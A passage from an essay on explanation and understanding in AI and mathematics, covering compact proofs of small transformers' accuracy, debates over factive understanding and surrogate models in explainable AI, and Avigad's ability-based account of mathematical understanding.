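Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed such a test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to return the largest number in a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer and one attention head, which sets how much weight each number in the sequence gets. There are 64⁴ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million, few enough to check them all. On average, the transformers got 99.92% of them right.

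The transformers give more attention to larger numbers, then copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy was 99.93%.

Gross and colleagues then used this explanation to prove a lower bound on a transformer's accuracy. Each proof consists of a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any transformer of this design, and a record of running that calculation on one transformer's weights. They measure the length of the proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and call the bound tight if it is close to the true accuracy.

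It is hard to get a short proof and a tight bound together, though either is easy alone. Proving that accuracy is at least zero takes almost no work, and running the transformer on every sequence gives the exact accuracy if the proof can be extremely long. Gross and colleagues devised 102 strategies, four of which appear below with averages over the 151 transformers.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
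|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.9% | about 1 billion |
| Check combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% | about 16,000 |
| Check only pairs of numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | about 2 million | 34.9% | about 8,000 |

The second strategy relies on the transformer's division into separate paths. For the sequence 5, 20, 40, 12, Gross and colleagues consider the simpler sequences that contain the 40, end in 12 and use at most one other number from the original. They prove that if the transformer is right about all of these, it is also right about the original. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points.

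The shorter strategies use the rest of the explanation. Where a proof does not follow part of the transformer in detail, it must assume the worst possible behavior from that part. Gross and colleagues describe this as a pessimistic version of the intervention test. Setting a component to zero shows what happens at that one value, whereas the proof covers the worst value.

### Why a short proof counts in favour of an explanation

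To shorten a proof without making its bound much looser, researchers have to treat many cases as one, which works only if the transformer processes them alike. For example, the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. Some of the shorter proofs replace the full table of attention values with this pattern. The closer a transformer's attention was to the pattern, the tighter the bound tended to be for proofs of the same length. In the clearest case, differences in closeness accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound.

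Gross and colleagues also measured how much each proof left unexplained, by counting the numbers that someone would still have to fill in by observation. Running every sequence through the model means recording 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion numbers. Shorter proofs generally left fewer numbers to fill in. Some correlation is expected, because a proof that goes through fewer cases will tend both to be shorter and to leave fewer numbers.

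The bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The last two strategies in the table are about equally long, but one guarantees twice the accuracy of the other. The cruder one takes the worst case of each of two quantities separately, even when these require the same input number to have different values. The better one first separates out an average, which removes most of the conflict.

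A more serious problem is that a proof can overstate how much small errors add up. The simple attention pattern approximates the full table well, and the transformer computes that table by multiplying several matrices. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the possible error came out orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became useless. A low score is therefore weak evidence against an explanation, while a high score is much better evidence for one, because the bound is a theorem and a false explanation would be unlikely to yield a tight bound with little computation.

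Later researchers have used the method to compare rival explanations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had explained how small networks learn to combine the elements of a group, such as the rotations of a shape, where one rotation followed by another gives a third. It proposed that the network represents each element as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, and four lines of evidence supported this. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) offered a new explanation and converted both explanations into proofs. The new one gave tighter bounds on accuracy with shorter proofs, and its bound was close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of the networks. This is a real improvement on weighing separate experiments, although many networks still lack a good bound.

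Another task studied is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that a well-known explanation of networks trained on this task left one component, the multilayer perceptron, as a black box. A later study described the component by listing its response to every input. Such a list compresses nothing, and measuring explanations by proof length automatically penalizes it.

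Researchers have not yet applied the method to the models that people mostly want explained. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to using the proofs on larger models is that they are hard to write, and researchers have so far written them by hand.

### What someone can do with a short proof

In the experiments with four numbers, the researchers first worked out how the transformers operate and then used that knowledge to write short proofs. This is good evidence that understanding helps people write short proofs, but much weaker evidence that people who receive short proofs will understand. Gross and colleagues do give an example of learning from a proof. They found that they could ignore most differences in one component without weakening the bound much, and concluded that the last number in the sequence has little effect through that component.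 But they say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

Someone given the 70% proof can have a computer check its two million operations, and she will then know that the transformer is right at least 70% of the time. This helps her decide whether to rely on the transformer, but she can't learn from the figure alone where it is likely to fail. A person is most likely to learn from the proof's general argument, but Gross and colleagues leave that out when they measure the proof's length, because it is so much shorter than the calculation.

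Now suppose that someone else knows only that the transformer copies what it attends to, and that each step up in size multiplies attention by 3.4. She can work out that 62, 62, 62, 63 is a close call, because the three 62s together get 3 units of attention for every 3.4 that go to the 63. She can also predict that if the multiplier fell below 3, the transformer would pay more attention to the wrong number. She has no proof of anything, but she can do more than the first person. (Asking them both to predict ordinary outputs would not reveal the difference, since anyone who knows the task can be right 99.9% of the time by picking the largest number.)

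Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a more extreme case, the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that can convince someone that a statement is true without giving them any idea why. Compact proofs are better, because their shortcuts follow the structure of the network. Even so, checking a proof only requires following its steps, and the result may not answer the reader's question. The refused applicant, whose income is 45, gains nothing from a proof that the lender rejects everyone with an income below 20. The rules would help her, and the short proof is a sign that such rules exist.

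This gap will matter more if software takes over writing proofs. At present, a short proof usually means that at least one person understood the network well enough to write it. A short proof written by software would show only that the network has a structure that makes the proof possible. Researchers would have to test people to find out whether they can use that structure. Kästner and Crook say that grasping a relevant part of a system involves using it to draw inferences, make decisions or complete tasks. The hand-built curve detector comes closer to such a test than any proof does, because someone had to use the explanation to set the weights. However, that person belonged to the team that had discovered the circuit.

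## The view that understanding comes first

Some philosophers reverse the usual order of definition. They start with understanding and define an explanation as whatever produces it. On this view, a printout of every weight in the mammogram classifier does not explain its readings, because it does not help anyone understand them.

### Defining explanation by what it produces

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld calls this a functional account because it defines explanations by what they do. A deductive argument and a diagram are both explanations if they both produce understanding, even if they have little else in common. This definition is of little use until we know what understanding is. According to Páez, Wilkenfeld is one of several philosophers who think that understanding requires the ability to work out how things would have gone if conditions had been different. If understanding were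 just a feeling of clarity, the refused applicant's horoscope could explain her refusal.

In *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, D'Alessandro and Lehet describe how Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos apply the functional account to proofs. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos borrow from psychology the idea of a schema, an organized mental representation of a subject that helps a person recognize, remember and reason about it. For example, a chess player with a good schema for the Sicilian Defence knows its main variations and the positions they lead to, so she can choose moves more quickly than a beginner, who has to calculate everything. On their account, people understand a piece of mathematics when they have a sufficiently well-organized schema in long-term memory. Roughly, a proof explains a theorem by improving the reader's schemas.

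D'Alessandro and Lehet also define explanation by understanding, which they call a noetic account, but they think that schemas are the wrong kind of understanding. One of their examples concerns calculator numbers. Take three digits that lie in a line on a calculator's keypad, and write them forwards and then backwards. The top row of a phone keypad, or the bottom row of most calculators, gives 123321. There are sixteen such numbers, and 37 divides all of them. We could check them one by one, but a short proof shows why. The three digits are evenly spaced, so we can call them a, a + d and a + 2d. The whole number is then

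111,111a + 12,210d = 1,221 × (91a + 10d),

and 1,221 is 3 × 11 × 37.

The proof explains the pattern well, but its readers learn almost nothing else about calculator numbers and little about arithmetic. D'Alessandro and Lehet conclude that a person can have an explanation without a rich schema. They also argue that a rich schema is not enough for having an explanation. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken drew on a century of work on graphs when they proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map. But their proof relies on a computer to check a huge number of cases, and the graph theorist Paul Seymour writes that he would still like to know the "real" reason why the theorem is true.

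The map example is a weaker objection to the functional account than the calculator numbers. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos could reply that Appel and Haken's proof uses schemas without improving them. D'Alessandro and Lehet find this hard to accept, because a proof could then explain a theorem only to someone who gained new understanding from it. A teacher who rereads a familiar proof gains no new understanding, and it would be odd to say that the proof has stopped explaining the theorem. But the functional account can avoid this result by counting a proof as explanatory if it would give understanding to someone who didn't yet have it.

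In place of schemas, D'Alessandro and Lehet propose that explanatory understanding comes from meeting certain objectives. They describe four overlapping families of objectives, without giving a single definition: connecting different subjects, gaining intuition and fluency, finding out what depends on what, and accounting for surprises, as the proof about 37 presumably does. They add that their account shows why rival theories of explanation work as well as they do. On their view, causes and unifying laws, for example, are common sources of understanding, and philosophers were wrong only to treat one source as the whole of explanation.

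D'Alessandro and Lehet also claim that the account is objective, because whether a proof meets such a goal doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about it. People differ in memory and style of reasoning, but they argue that people are similar enough to gain understanding from mostly the same things. Explanation still depends on human psychology, even though it doesn't depend on opinion. For example, creatures that could take in a million cases at a glance might find Appel and Haken's proof illuminating.

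### A truth that nobody grasps and a falsehood that helps

D'Alessandro and Lehet allow three versions of the noetic account, on which an explanation is information that does, typically would, or could produce understanding. The first version implies that if the lender seals its two rules in an envelope, they explain nothing until someone reads them. This seems wrong, since a textbook contains explanations before anyone reads it. The third version may also count the printout of weights as an explanation, because a reader with unlimited time and memory might gain understanding from it.

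The best version of this view seems to be that an explanation is something that would typically produce understanding. On this version, the sealed rules count as an explanation and the printout does not, although we still have to say who the typical reader is. Defenders of the objective view would agree that the rules count, so the two sides disagree mainly about truths that people can state but cannot understand.

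Falsehoods are a harder problem for the noetic account. Páez gives the example of a subway map, which distorts distances and the course of the tunnels so that passengers can follow it. The map has to get the lines, stations and connections right, but greater accuracy in other respects would make it worse. If explanations are whatever produces understanding, and a partly false map produces understanding, then an explanation can be partly false. The account's defenders can avoid this conclusion only by holding that understanding is factive, meaning that it requires truth.

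Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires true beliefs. Duncan Pritchard imagines someone who believes that vandals burned down his house, when faulty wiring caused the fire. This person clearly does not understand why his house burned down. Páez replies with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be absurd to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse. Moderate factivists require only the central beliefs to be true. Catherine Elgin goes further and calls the idealizations of science "felicitous falsehoods", which she considers a permanent part of scientific understanding.

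The examples of the house and the bridge are compatible. The errors in Newton's theory are too small to affect a bridge, but the belief about vandals is wrong about what caused the fire, so the homeowner who buys stronger locks will be no safer from another one. Defenders of a noetic account can therefore accept the engineer's explanation and reject the homeowner's, provided that they judge understanding by what people can do with their beliefs and not by how satisfied they are.

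### Páez's argument about opaque models

Páez applies this dispute to XAI. His argument has four premises:

1. An explanation has to be true.
2. Nobody can give a true explanation of how an opaque model reached its output.
3. People can understand something by means of representations that are not strictly true.
4. The purpose of XAI is to make models and their outputs understandable.

Páez concludes that XAI should stop looking for explanations and aim directly at understanding. Unlike Wilkenfeld, who redefines explanation, he keeps the strict traditional meaning and concludes that most of what XAI researchers produce does not qualify. He says the word would lose any definite meaning if it covered everything that helps people understand a model. Much of this difference is about how to use the word "explanation", since both would judge an XAI method by the understanding it produces.

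Páez defends the requirement of truth by pointing out that without it, we would have to accept Ptolemy's astronomy and the phlogiston theory of burning as genuine explanations. He also has reasons for preferring understanding that don't concern truth. Science students are expected to become experts and master the best explanations in their field, but no one expects a doctor or a parole officer to become a computer scientist. Their needs depend on their background and on what they want to do.

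The claim that no true explanation is available is the weakest premise. Páez first based it on the randomness in how developers train networks and on the millions of interdependent values inside them. In *Axe the X in XAI*, he develops it into a reply to Erasmus and colleagues, who hold that even the most complex network is explainable. He argues that their thesis is trivial if an explanation is just the set of causes, whether or not anyone knows them, and false if it means that somebody can always give a true description of those causes.

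His first reason is that networks are nonlinear, so the effect of changing one input depends on all the others, and nobody can translate the weights into the role of each input. His second is that many different settings of the weights would fit the training data equally well, so he argues that nobody can verify which of them produced the output. He grants that there is a true description of the model, but says it is "forever inaccessible to human subjects".

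The argument about rival settings fails for anyone who has the model. It shows that we couldn't infer the weights from the training data, but developers can read them from a file. Outsiders may well lack access to that file, but only because a company keeps it secret. The appeal to randomness also fails, because randomness mostly affects training, and Páez himself says that a trained model does not behave randomly. The remaining argument is that the true description is too long and complicated for people to use. This gives XAI a reason to aim at understanding, but not to accept falsehoods when a shorter truth is available, such as the fact that the applicant would have got her loan with one fewer late payment.

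Páez has another argument against Erasmus and colleagues that does not depend on access. Hempel explicitly denied that a summary of finitely many particular facts could be a law, and a list of weights is a collection of such facts about one network. So the printout may fail Hempel's test even if every number in it is correct. Erasmus and colleagues could answer that the weights determine a reading for any image of the right format, including images not yet taken, and so are more like a law than Páez allows.

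### Success in using a system

Philosophers often describe understanding as "grasping" how things fit together. Páez replaces this metaphor with a test of whether a person can successfully use what they know. He draws on Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, and on Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski.

De Regt describes a student who can say, correctly, that carbon dioxide causes global warming. She doesn't understand the warming unless she can connect it to carbon dioxide using a model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect. For De Regt, understanding is a skill, and the standards for it change over time. In the seventeenth century, scientists found mechanics intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact. In the eighteenth, after the success of Newton's theory of gravitation, they took action at a distance as the model of intelligibility. Páez also treats understanding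 as a skill that depends on context. He agrees with De Regt that understanding need not be factive, so a theory can provide it even if it is false, as long as it is intelligible and consistent and fits the evidence.

Páez takes a more specific test of understanding from Kuorikoski and Ylikoski. They hold that someone who understands a phenomenon can say what would have happened if things had been different, and how to bring about a desired change. Ylikoski adds that we judge understanding by people's performance, not by guessing what is in their heads. On this approach, researchers can test experimentally whether an XAI method gives people understanding.

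Kuorikoski and Ylikoski think that understanding is factive. Páez objects that we can't verify many statements about what would have happened, so the ability to make them can't require truth. This worry is reasonable for the climate, since we have only one Earth, but much weaker for AI models. If the applicant says that she would have scored 20 with one fewer late payment, the lender can enter the changed application and check. In XAI we can therefore insist that people's conclusions about the model be true, even if they reach them with the help of something false. Páez needs this distinction, because if the conclusions could be false too, it would be unclear what it meant to use a system successfully.

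### When a surrogate may be false

Critics of XAI complain that post hoc explanations (those that another method supplies after a model has produced its output) are mere rationalizations, which fit the output but may not identify what produced it. Some researchers do not see this as a fault. Páez cites Upol Ehsan and colleagues, who point out that people invent plausible reasons when they don't know their actual reasons, and that we accept the invented ones as giving some insight.

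Surrogate models are an obvious target for the complaint. LIME's linear model, for instance, may stand in for a nonlinear system, and the two sometimes give different outputs. But many scientific models have the same faults. To explain why a gas's pressure rises as its volume shrinks (Boyle's law), physicists imagine molecules that are infinitely small and never collide, though no real gas has such molecules. If their model can provide understanding despite working differently from a real gas and sometimes being wrong, the same faults shouldn't prevent a surrogate from doing so.

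Páez uses this comparison against Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, who had argued that XAI should not concentrate on surrogates because they resemble scientific models. He borrows Elgin's phrase "true enough". A model can be true enough because it is approximately true, is wrong only in irrelevant respects, or fails only in cases we don't care about.

One surrogate of this kind for the lender's model refuses everyone with debts above 40 and uses the lender's first rule for everyone else. It describes the model falsely, because the lender would approve someone with an income of 100, a debt of 50 and no late payments. But it always gives the right decision for applicants with incomes up to 60, because subtracting a debt above 40 from their income leaves less than 20. Believing the surrogate would therefore do no harm to an applicant who earns 45 and is wondering whether to borrow more.

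If her income rises to 80, with a debt of 50 and no late payments, she would score 30 and get the loan. But the surrogate would predict a rejection, so if she relied on it and didn't apply, she would miss out on the loan. The comparison with science therefore justifies using the surrogate only if people know where it stops working. Physicists know roughly when they can treat a gas as ideal. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that a local approximation is at best incomprehensible, and at worst misleading, to someone who doesn't know its limits.

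Other errors are inexcusable even within a stated range. Suppose most people with late payments live in one district, and a surrogate uses that district to predict the lender's refusals. It may match nearly all the lender's decisions, although the lender never looks at addresses. An applicant who moved house to improve her chances would be making the same kind of mistake as the man who blamed vandals for his fire. A regulator who trusted the surrogate would accuse the lender of the wrong offence. Counting how often the surrogate and the model agree may not reveal the error, but changing only the address on an application will, because the model's score stays the same.

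A surrogate that is right about most applicants may still be wrong about a particular one. A researcher studying the lender's overall behaviour can tolerate a few such errors, but a bank that must give an applicant reasons for refusing her cannot, since the surrogate may be wrong about her.

### Páez's conditions for surrogates

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez is more cautious about the comparison with science. He argues that surrogates simple enough for laypeople, such as short decision trees, fit neither of two standard kinds of idealization. Scientists use Galilean idealizations to make a problem manageable, and hope to remove the distortions once they have better mathematics or faster computers. Nobody plans to do this with a surrogate, because a surrogate without distortions would be the original model. Aristotelian idealizations leave out everything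 except the factors that make a difference. Surrogates can't be relied on to do this, Páez argues, because there are usually many equally accurate ones that use different features, which researchers call the Rashomon effect.

Páez concludes that a simple surrogate is a tool whose value lies in what it helps people do, not in how closely it resembles the original model. He requires that the surrogate approximate the original's performance to a reasonable degree and that user studies show people can interpret it.

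The surrogate that attributes refusals to the district could meet both conditions, since it agrees with the lender's model on nearly all ordinary applications and anyone can follow it. The ground truth for a surrogate is the model it stands in for, although Páez says that surrogates have no known ground truth. If one surrogate uses late payments and another uses addresses, which of them is right depends on how the lender's model makes its decisions. A surrogate must therefore also match the model's output when someone changes one feature and leaves the others alone.

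Räz identifies two threats to objectivity, dependence on the subject and loss of truth, and thinks nobody can completely avoid either. Páez's test of success deals fairly well with dependence on the subject, because the applicant's predictions are right or wrong however much she likes the surrogate. The test protects her from falsehood only in the kinds of cases someone has tested.

### Using a simpler model from the start

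The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should avoid surrogates and use models they can interpret from the start. In a passage that Páez quotes, she writes that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". If an explanation were completely faithful to what the original model computes, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original.

This is a good argument against surrogates for whole models, but it doesn't apply to every explanation. An explanation that covers only part of what the model does can be faithful without being a replacement. For example, the statement that one fewer late payment would have changed a lending decision can be completely true, but a lender couldn't use it in place of the model to decide other applications.

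Rudin's proposal is most attractive where simple models are as accurate as opaque ones, and two of Páez's own examples suggest that they sometimes are. Benjamin Letham, Rudin and their colleagues predicted stroke risk with a short list of if-then rules. The list performed about as well as a support vector machine, a common type of opaque model, and not much worse than a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Jongbin Jung and colleagues studied 165,000 decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. Their rules used only a defendant's age and past failures to appear in court, but performed as well as random forests with 64 features.

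Páez presents both as surrogates, but the researchers fitted these rules to the data rather than to an opaque model, so a hospital or court could use the rules in place of such a model. Only his third example is strictly a surrogate. Osbert Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a random forest that classified patients by their risk of diabetes, and the tree performed worse than the forest.

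However, simple kinds of model are not always easy to understand. Páez quotes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's remark that a very long list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The successes also come from data in which each feature already means something to people, such as age or a missed court date. Räz notes that deep networks may be the better choice for unstructured, high-dimensional data. Mammograms are an example, since no single pixel means anything to a radiologist. The lender can publish its two rules and do without surrogates, but a hospital can do the same only if someone finds rules that classify mammograms as well as the network does.

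## Avigad's ability approach to understanding

Mathematicians keep looking for new proofs of theorems they already know are true, and often prefer them to the old ones. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) infers from this that people want something more from a proof than the knowledge that its conclusion is true. He calls it understanding, and argues that it consists of abilities to reason. Unlike Wilkenfeld, or D'Alessandro and Lehet, he does not define explanation in terms of understanding.

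### Two proofs of one theorem

Avigad's example goes back to the ancient Greek mathematician Diophantus. The number 5 is a sum of two squares, 2² + 1², and so is 13, which is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, in two ways: 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². In general, if two numbers are each a sum of two integer squares, then so is their product.

One proof needs only school algebra. Call the numbers a² + b² and c² + d², multiply them, then subtract 2abcd in one place and add it back in another:

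(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²

= (a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²)

= (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Every step is easy to check, but Avigad thinks that the proof leaves the result mysterious.

The other proof uses the Gaussian integers. To make one, take a square root of −1, called i, multiply it by any integer b, and add any integer a, which gives a + bi. The number −i is also a square root of −1, so a correct calculation that uses only addition and multiplication stays correct when we replace i with −i throughout. Making this replacement in a number α = a + bi gives its conjugate, a − bi, written α*. It follows that the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates, or (αβ)* = α*β*.

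The norm of α is α multiplied by its conjugate:

N(α) = αα* = (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² − i²b² = a² + b².

The norms of Gaussian integers are therefore exactly the sums of two integer squares. Since we can multiply factors in any order, the norm of a product is the product of the norms:

N(αβ) = αβ(αβ)* = αβα*β* = αα*ββ* = N(α)N(β).

The proof now takes one line. If x = N(α) and y = N(β), then xy = N(αβ), which is a sum of two squares.

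According to Avigad, people who see this proof for the first time typically have an "aha moment", and even experts still enjoy it. He takes the feeling as a sign that there is something to explain, but the explanation has to come from what readers of the proof are able to do.

Someone who has only checked the algebra can put a = 2, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2 into the formula and find that 65 = 4² + 7². If she forgets the formula, she has to rediscover the trick with 2abcd. Nothing in the proof suggests where 65 = 8² + 1² comes from.

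A reader who has absorbed the second proof can recover the formula by multiplying a + bi by c + di, which gives (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i. She can also find both pairs of squares by multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i and by 3 − 2i, which both have norm 13. The products are 4 + 7i and 8 − i, with norms 4² + 7² and 8² + 1².

She can even prove a theorem she hasn't seen before, that the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form. If she replaces i with √−2, the norm of a + b√−2 is a² + 2b², and the rest of the proof still works. For example, 3 is 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 is 3² + 2 × 1², and their product, 33, is 1² + 2 × 4².

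A good algebraist might discover all of this from the first proof by changing signs and trying other coefficients, while a student who memorized the second proof might discover none of it. We can say only that the second proof makes these abilities much easier to acquire, once the reader has learned an unfamiliar number system.

### Steiner and the properties of a proof

Philosophers have more often attributed the difference between two such proofs to the proofs themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) traces the idea to Aristotle, who distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". The ancient commentator Proclus used this distinction to criticize Euclid. To prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, Euclid extends one side and considers the angle outside the triangle. Proclus objected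 that the angles would have the same sum even if nobody extended the side, so the outside angle can't be the reason for it.

The philosopher Mark Steiner began the modern debate in 1978. He held that an explanatory proof makes it evident that the result depends on a property that characterizes something in the theorem. If we replace that thing with a related one and keep the idea of the proof, we should get a related theorem. The proof with Gaussian integers seems to pass this test, since replacing i with a square root of −2 gave the theorem about a² + 2b².

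Steiner's test is close to one of the abilities described above, but he uses it to assess a proof, while Avigad focuses on the reader. The second proof can be varied in this way even if no one ever does so. A student who has copied it out has a proof that is explanatory by Steiner's standard, yet she may be unable to do anything with it except copy it again. One can accept both accounts, since Steiner's describes a feature of the proof that she has missed and Avigad's describes what she could do if she had grasped it.

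Avigad also points out that people praise proofs for being simple, general, deep or insightful, as well as for being explanatory. At least some of these qualities affect understanding. For instance, a simpler proof is easier to understand, and a more general argument gives a broader understanding of its subject.

A dispute about proof by induction shows another advantage of asking about abilities. To prove by induction that every whole number from 1 upwards has some property, one proves it for 1, and then proves that whenever a number has the property, so does the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Marc Lange's argument that such proofs do not explain their theorems. Lange points out that one could equally well start at 5 and work both upwards and downwards. If both kinds of proof were explanatory, the cases of 1 and 5 would each help to explain the other, but explanations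 aren't supposed to be circular. Alan Baker replies that the two kinds of proof are not equally explanatory.

Being able to reason from 1 to 5 and also from 5 to 1 is not circular. We can therefore ask what a student gains from an inductive proof without first deciding whether Lange or Baker is right, though this leaves their own question open.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

In 1908, the mathematician Henri Poincaré asked whether understanding a proof means checking that each step is correct. He thought that almost everyone demands more. In the passage that Avigad quotes, he says that people also want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another, and that they are dissatisfied as long as the steps seem "engendered by caprice". For example, the subtraction of 2abcd in the algebraic proof is legitimate, but a reader may still wonder how anybody thought of it.

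Avigad's account of reasoning helps explain what such a reader lacks. He describes reasoning as movement towards some goal through a series of epistemic states, meaning what the reasoner knows or has in view at each point. Each step changes the state by introducing an object, recalling a definition or drawing a conclusion. At nearly every point there are a huge number of legitimate steps, and most of them lead nowhere. After multiplying out the two sums of squares, for instance, one could subtract and add back any quantity. A reader checking the proof needs to see only that the chosen step is legitimate, but whoever found the proof had to choose that step from all the others.

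For Avigad, knowledge at any moment is a fixed stock of definitions, theorems and proofs. Understanding enables people to use that stock and add to it. The two readers of the theorem about squares may know the same facts about 5, 13 and 65 but differ in how well they can use them.

Avigad concludes that understanding a proof includes the ability to discover it and others like it. Taken literally, this is too demanding, because many students who would never have invented the Gaussian integers understand the second proof. Elsewhere he gives a weaker version that seems about right, in which the reader sees how someone could have discovered the proof. He finds support in the work of the philosophers Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris, who argue that understanding a proof requires seeing it as the result of a rational plan. Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, add that logicians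 and philosophers of mathematics have long treated the verification of proofs as a central topic but have paid comparatively little attention to how people understand them.

### From methods to abilities

Before turning to abilities, Avigad described mathematical activity in *Mathematical method and proof* (2006) as a spectrum, with routine calculation at one end and blind search or divine inspiration at the other. Mathematical methods make as much of the work routine as possible, so that people can save hard thought for problems that need it. The Gaussian integers do this for sums of squares. Instead of searching for two squares that add up to 65, one can multiply 2 + i by 3 + 2i to get 4 + 7i, which gives 65 = 4² + 7².

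At that stage he took a method to be a fallible procedure that one might sketch as a programmer sketches a program. He later decided that procedures were too fine-grained. Suppose a mathematician recognizes that a statement about whole numbers is a special case of a general theorem in algebra. Avigad argues that her understanding lies in being able to recognize this, whatever process she uses. Another mathematician might use a different process, and we would not want to say that only one of them understood. He therefore proposed in *Understanding proofs* (2008), and again two years later, describing understanding by the abilities needed for the relevant steps of reasoning.

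The later of these papers, *Understanding, formal verification, and the philosophy of mathematics* (2010), connects the proposal with software that helps people write proofs in complete logical detail. Early twentieth-century logicians had simple models of mathematical inference, which were enough for studying what can be proved in principle. Avigad argues that building this software requires richer models of mathematical language and inference, and that philosophers can learn from them.

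On a standard view, an ordinary proof is correct only if it shows that a fully detailed version exists. This raises a puzzle, because the detailed version may be enormously long and a single error would invalidate it, yet mathematicians who have never seen it are confident in the ordinary proof, often rightly. Avigad's short answer is that they understand such proofs rather than check them formally. On his approach, this means that they have abilities that let them reach the right verdict without going through every detail.

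The account still includes procedures, because some abilities depend on others. Adding numbers of several digits, for example, requires the ability to add single digits and keep track of place value. Avigad accommodates this by treating an ability as a specification of a method, or of a family of methods, that defines what the method must achieve but not how. A method can then call on other methods, as one part of a program calls on another.

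With this structure, we can say what is wrong when someone fails. Suppose a child adds 27 and 15 and writes 312. She has correctly added 7 and 5 to get 12, and 2 and 1 to get 3, but she can't yet carry the ten. Her teacher can work this out without a theory of how children's brains represent numbers.

The example also helps answer an objection that Avigad expects from researchers in education, that abilities are only the outward signs of understanding. These researchers often distinguish procedural knowledge, the ability to carry out calculations, from conceptual knowledge, the deeper kind that lets a student cope with new problems. Avigad replies that abilities can themselves explain behaviour if we describe them in enough detail. A missing ability explains the answer 312, and would also explain the same child's wrong answers to other sums.

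Avigad is less clear about where this places him in cognitive science, where some accounts describe thought by the behaviour it produces and others by the mental representations behind it. He says his approach is closer to the second kind, but he also means it to leave open how people, communities or machines realize their abilities. These claims are compatible if he is describing a level between behaviour and mental representations. On this reading, two children who both carry the ten correctly have the same ability, and the same underlying abilities, even if one pictures a column of figures and the other hears the numbers spoken.

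### Concepts as bundles of abilities

People also speak of understanding a concept, such as that of a group in mathematics. The rotations of a shape, for example, form a group. Psychologists explain everyday concepts such as "dog" partly by typical examples, since some dogs are more typical than others. This doesn't work well for groups because, although some are more familiar than others, every mathematical object either is a group or isn't.

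Definitions don't fully capture a concept. A child may have a solid grasp of the counting numbers without knowing their definition in set theory, and a student may know the definition of a group but understand very little about groups. Seeing more examples isn't enough either, since nobody comes to understand numbers better just by seeing more of them. Avigad thinks that seeing how a concept fits into a wider theory matters at least as much.

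Avigad proposes looking at how people answer when we ask what they mean by saying that someone understands something. If a teacher says that a student understands groups and we ask her to elaborate, she will probably say that the student can state the definition, recognize and produce examples, tell different types of group apart, and apply theorems about them. On this proposal, understanding a concept means having a bundle of such abilities.

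Bundles of abilities explain why understanding the concept of a group comes in degrees, even though being a group does not. An expert has a larger bundle than a student, and both bundles may grow. Bundles also make sense of talk about the understanding of a whole research community, which is hard to explain by what is in one person's head. For example, number theorists say that Bernhard Riemann's work on the zeta function made it possible for Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin to prove the prime number theorem in 1896, a result about how common prime numbers are. Part of Riemann's work was writing down a definition, which Avigad counts as an advance in understanding because of the reasoning it enabled other mathematicians to do.

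The bundles of abilities have no fixed contents, which Avigad regards as a merit because our ordinary talk about concepts is just as vague. This vagueness is less useful in an examination, where two examiners with different lists of abilities could disagree about whether the same student understands groups, and the proposal gives no way to choose between the lists. The examiners would at least know what they disagreed about, which they might not if they argued over whether she had "really grasped" the concept.

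### Leaving open how abilities are realized

Avigad's main claim about method is that a theory of mathematical understanding only needs to describe the relevant abilities and show how they account for what people achieve and value in mathematics. It doesn't have to describe how brains, computer programs, neural networks or communities come to have these abilities, which he leaves to cognitive science, computer science, and the history and sociology of mathematics.

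His work on Euclid shows this division of labour. Euclid proves that if we extend one side of a triangle, the outside angle is greater than either of the two opposite inside angles. In the triangle ABC, extend BC to D, and let E be the midpoint of AC. Draw a line from B through E to F, so that EF equals BE. The triangles ABE and CFE are congruent, so the angle ACF is equal to the angle at A. But ACF is clearly smaller than the outside angle ACD, so the angle at A is smaller too.

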